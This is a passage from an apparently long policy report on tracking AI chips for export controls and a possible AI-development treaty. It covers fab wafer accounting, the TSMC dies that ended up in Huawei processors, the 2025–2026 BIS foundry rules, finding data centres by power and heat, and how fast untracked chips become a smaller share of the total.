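These measures work best when the government keeping the register wants to find the missing chips. Even then, enforcement can fall short, as it did with China's mining ban. A government that is hiding the chips itself can leave its own facilities off the register, refuse inspectors entry and imprison informants. Rahman rates no measure above "medium" against a state.

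An American register would do little to track chips in China. It would not include chips made in Chinese factories, and it would list smuggled chips only as missing from somewhere else. Knowing that chips are missing would still help with export controls, because the United States or a friendly government can often reach the last registered owner even if it cannot reach the chips.

A treaty would also require each side to compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence and with manufacturers' records, and to insist on visiting places where they did not match. Rahman thinks these methods together could expose a state's secret project, though none would do so alone. That seems plausible for a project using thousands of chips but doubtful for one using a few hundred, which could have been bought second-hand before the register existed.

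## Verification at chip factories and large data centres

Fabs, the factories that make chips from silicon wafers, are easier to keep track of than a few hundred second-hand servers. They are among the most expensive industrial plants, and inspectors inside one could count almost everything it produces. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but there are more of them than advanced fabs.

### Why advanced fabs are easy to find

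Outside China, TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all advanced processors, in a few dozen plants at most. New plants take years to build. TSMC started construction in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A large advanced fab can draw more than 100 megawatts, four times as much as the cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier, and TSMC alone uses about 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity.

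The most advanced fabs print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. Each is about the size of a bus, and ASML's engineers install it and help keep it running, so the company knows where its machines are long after the sale. Nvidia does not have comparable information about H100 chips that have been resold.

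China is the main exception. Export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer) with an older type of machine that many ordinary fabs also use. A count of EUV machines would therefore miss SMIC. Foreign agencies can still find its fabs because the buildings and their power supplies are large, but they would need inspectors inside to measure the output.

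### From wafer to finished chip

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. Over about three months, the fab prints many copies of a design, called dies, on it, layer by layer. A probe tests every die, a saw separates them, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base with electrical connections. In a data-centre chip, the packager also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die. After a final test, the chip is ready for a circuit board.

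Manufacturers already keep detailed records of each step, because a finished advanced wafer is worth more than $10,000. Inspectors could compare those records with their own counts.

| Step | What an inspector could count | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Blank wafers, and the masks in use | The declared design may not be the real one |
| Wafer test | Working and failed dies | Someone may keep failed dies instead of destroying them |
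| Packaging | Dies and memory stacks going in, chips coming out | Some dies may go to an undeclared packager |
| Final test | Finished chips, by serial number | The first buyer may resell them |

Masks are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Every design needs its own set, so inspectors could examine the masks to check whether a wafer would become AI processors or phone chips.

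Memory is a useful second check because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards don't use it or need advanced packaging, so inspectors would have to count gaming chips at the first two steps.

### A balance for 1,000 wafers

The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres. A standard formula estimates how many fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* when each has area *S*:

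dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the terms are about 87 and 23, and their unrounded difference rounds down to 63 dies.

Suppose that 75 per cent of the dies work and 95 per cent of those survive packaging. Manufacturers keep the real figures secret, so these are only plausible values. Nvidia can use many dies with small defects, because the H100 needs only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. The balance for 1,000 wafers is then

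1,000 × 63 = 63,000 dies

63,000 × 0.75 = 47,250 working dies

47,250 × 0.95 ≈ 44,900 finished chips

An inspector who counted only the wafers would have to guess the share of working dies. If that share could be between 70 and 80 per cent, the output could be between 41,900 and 47,900 chips. An error of about 3,000 chips in either direction could hide enough hardware for five of Rahman's 34-site training networks.

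Wafer test results would remove most of that error, because the inspector would know how many dies worked. If the remaining records agreed to within half a per cent, the unexplained difference would be about 225 chips.

An inspector can check those records against memory purchases. Each H100 has five active memory stacks, so packaging 47,250 dies takes about 236,000 stacks. If the packager had used 250,000, the inspector would have to ask what happened to the other 14,000, which is enough for about 2,750 more chips.

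Even very good accounting can leave many chips unaccounted for when volumes are large. If it missed half a per cent of a million chips, the missing 5,000 could complete a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Chips are also small enough that a standard carrier of 25 wafers would yield about 1,100 H100s, so inspectors would need to watch the production line continuously or seal the exits between visits.

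### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

The best-known failure of control at a fab concerned where the dies ended up, not how many were made. The United States has restricted Huawei's supply of chips since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, nevertheless ordered dies from TSMC that turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The research firm TechInsights found one of these dies in 2024 when it took a processor apart. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist.

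American officials considered fining TSMC a billion dollars or more, according to Tweakers' Dutch account of Reuters reporting. One analyst argued that TSMC could be liable because the risk of chips it made reaching a company like Huawei had been too high.

Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated nearly three million. An Ascend 910B has roughly a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, so two million of them would equal about 650,000 H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia hardware smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and the dies came through one customer of one manufacturer. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's computing power, because the company still had to package the dies and find memory for them.

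TSMC must have known almost exactly how many dies it made for Sophgo, but it did not establish who would use them. Fully accounting for every wafer and chip would have shown nothing wrong, because every die went to the declared customer. The design was a better warning, since a small company was ordering very large processors in very large numbers. Once the problem was discovered, TSMC could stop making more dies but could not recover the ones it had delivered.

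### The rules for foundries and packaging firms

The American response was to make manufacturers suspicious by default. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published in January 2025, applies to foundries, which make chips that other companies design, and to packaging firms. They must presume that a processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that they could originally overcome this presumption in three ways:

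- An approved or authorised designer could attest that the chip's total processing performance and performance density were below the export limits.
- The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging firm could make a similar attestation.

Transistors are the switches that make up a chip, and a foundry can estimate how many a chip has from the area of its die. The H100 has 80 billion, far above the threshold, while many phone processors are below it.

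The second and third ways let a designer that BIS had never examined get advanced chips without a licence. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says Chinese designers obtained high-performance processors through independent packaging firms. Enforcement was also in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a House member's call for the government to apply the rule.

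The rule of 19 November 2026, better known for its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, closes both routes for many designers. According to the National Law Review, these are designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in a country that the United States lists for certain security concerns, such as China, or in one of the five countries, such as Malaysia, to which exporters now need a US licence to send AI chips. These designers must generally be approved or authorised. A foundry has to check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately. The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

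The rule also requires a licence for restricted chips made for any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chips are going. The government's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek but no company from mainland China. Authorised status is a looser category for unlisted designers, but Holland & Knight note that it is open only to companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries. Israeli companies can't qualify, so those without approval faced immediate disruption. In April, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

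TSMC reacted within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the company told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. Before the halt, according to one source in the report, some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, but Reuters could not verify how those arrangements worked. Affected designers can generally still use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

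The new checks affect many harmless products. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* says that TSMC also held up orders from designers outside China, and that the 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old and common in phones, televisions and cars. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry source told the Financial Times that the government would probably license such chips, but that waiting for licences could delay production. TSMC has not confirmed the reported pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

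This burden is still much smaller than that of keeping a register of gaming cards. A foundry has to investigate only the companies whose chips it makes, and it already has a contract with each of them and engineers who are in touch with them.

If the November rule had applied when Sophgo placed its orders, TSMC would have needed a licence and BIS could have asked questions. A better-disguised customer might still go undetected. TSMC's new guidance calls for scrutiny of major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe or the United States. Much of that evidence comes from the customer, as it did when Company-1 allegedly deceived Super Micro.

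Approving designers also does not stop approved chips from being diverted. Nvidia is on the list of approved designers, and the servers in the Super Micro case contained its chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways for a Chinese company to get computing power that it is not allowed to buy: using foreign foundries, renting chips abroad, and diverting chips through other countries. Blocking the use of foreign foundries may send more orders to SMIC, whose factories American officials cannot inspect.

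### Finding large data centres

Data centres are easier to build than fabs, and many more companies know how to build them. Agencies can find the large ones in three ways. Satellite images show the construction site, and later the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. The electricity company knows how much power the site uses. Nearly all of that power turns into heat that the building has to release, and infrared cameras can detect it from a distance.

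All three signals are weaker at smaller sites. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1,300 watts, roughly as much as an average American household.

| H100s at one site | Power before cooling | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 128 MW | Years of construction, a substation, rows of cooling units |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | A large hall with cooling units and a strong grid connection |
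| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Cooling equipment that would also suit a factory or hospital |
| 100 | 130 kW | About as much electricity as a supermarket |
| 16 | 20 kW | Nothing unusual |

Heat detection can reveal a large cluster of AI chips but not a small one. A roof of 200 square metres receives up to about 200 kilowatts in full sun, ten times the heat from 16 H100s. Taking the image at night removes the sunlight, but bakeries, laundries and heated offices still give off as much heat as the chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s under a roof of 10,000 square metres releases about 2.5 kilowatts per square metre throughout the night, more than twice the heat of full sun.

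Satellites and power meters would already miss some substantial training runs. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international research group released in 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what fifteen servers with eight H100s each would draw.

When a site is large enough to find, its power supply also gives a rough measure of its computing power. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, 25.5 megawatts would run 2,500 servers with 20,000 H100s. If the servers held B200s, which draw about 14.3 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the same power would run about 14,300 chips. National Law Review puts the B200's total processing performance at about 36,000, so those chips would equal about 32,000 H100s. An analyst who did not know which chips were inside could therefore be wrong by 60 per cent, even with an exact power reading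 and every server running at full load.

Power readings cannot show what the computers are doing, either. Weather forecasting and molecular simulations also keep large machines busy for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies such work as AI training. Software that also monitors network traffic and the activity of each chip does better. In tests with cooperating cloud operators, it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

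These uncertainties are tolerable for large sites because inspectors can visit them, so remote detection only has to identify the sites to inspect. One team making two or three visits a week would need a few months to cover Malaysia's 55 large data centres.

### Factories, large sites and scattered chips

| | Advanced fabs | Large data centres | Scattered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Wafers, dies, memory stacks, finished chips | Buildings and megawatts, then servers | Single chips or small groups of them |
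| How many objects | A few dozen plants | 55 in Malaysia, perhaps a few thousand worldwide | Millions of chips, in any building with enough power |
| Main signals | Equipment sales, power use, factory records | Construction, grid connections, heat | Sales records, informants, location checks |
| Typical error | About 7% from wafers alone, under 1% with test records | Up to about 60% in computing power, judging by electricity | More than fivefold between low and high estimates of smuggling |
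| Cost of one missed case | More than two million dies in the Huawei case | 20,000 H100s, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | Sixteen H100s, which matter mainly if many such sites work together |

The errors for chip factories and data centres come from the worked examples above, so real inspections could be more or less accurate. The error for scattered chips is the range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

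The number of objects falls from right to left in the table, but missing one does more harm. An agency loses little by overlooking one small site, whereas a single mistake at TSMC may have supplied as much computing power as two years of smuggling. It therefore makes sense to station inspectors permanently at fabs but not at small sites.

### New supply and the installed base

A control at a fab affects only chips that the fab has yet to make. How much that matters depends on how fast new chips outnumber the old ones. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every nine months, the share that today's chips still supply after *t* months is

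share = 2^(−*t* ÷ 9)

Three years is 36 months, or four doublings, so the share falls to one-sixteenth.

| Years from now | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 18 months | Production frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The table treats all of today's chips as untracked. If governments could account for nine tenths of them, the untracked share of the stock would fall from a tenth to about 0.6 per cent after three years of rapid growth. If production were frozen, the share would stay at a tenth even as chips broke down, because tracked and untracked chips should fail at about the same rate.

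### Export controls and a halt to AI development

American export controls are mainly meant to keep Chinese developers behind the leaders, so their success depends on relative computing power. If American companies keep buying new chips at the current pace and the fabs stop supplying unapproved designers, the hardware already smuggled into China will lose most of its competitive value in three years. For this purpose, a good control on new chips is worth more than an expensive search for old ones, though the advantage shrinks if SMIC's output also grows quickly.

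Old chips remain useful in absolute terms because the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. MIRI's treaty proposal cites an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, three years from now a thousand H100s could do what 27,000 can do today. Export controls at chip factories therefore cannot keep a fixed level of capability from someone who already has the hardware.

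A treaty that halts AI development has to stop training runs above a fixed size, so it depends much more on tracking chips already sold. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If 1 per cent of them were unrecorded, 157,000 would be missing. On the assumptions used earlier, about 290 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's upper limit, in 100 days, so the missing chips could support more than 500 such runs at once.

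A halt in chip production would be relatively easy to verify. Ansari mentions a proposal to monitor the fabs' electricity use, and inspectors could confirm that no wafers were entering the line. But a freeze would also preserve the untracked share of existing chips, which continued production would have reduced. A coalition planning a freeze would therefore have good reason to register existing chips first, while manufacturers and dealers still have recent sales records.

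A freeze would also interfere with better hardware controls, because closed fabs could not make chips that contain them. Some researchers want chips to have tamper-resistant meters that count their operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. With computing power doubling every nine months, chips made before the meters would supply only about 2.5 per cent of the total four years after the meters went into production.

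The coalition could instead let fabs make metered chips only as replacements, so that owners hand in an old chip for each new one of equal power. That would keep total computing power constant while improving oversight of declared hardware. It would not cover undeclared chips, because their owners would have to reveal them to take part. Waiting is also risky, because Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, and developing and spreading the meters would take about as long as the period in which a few companies still control production.
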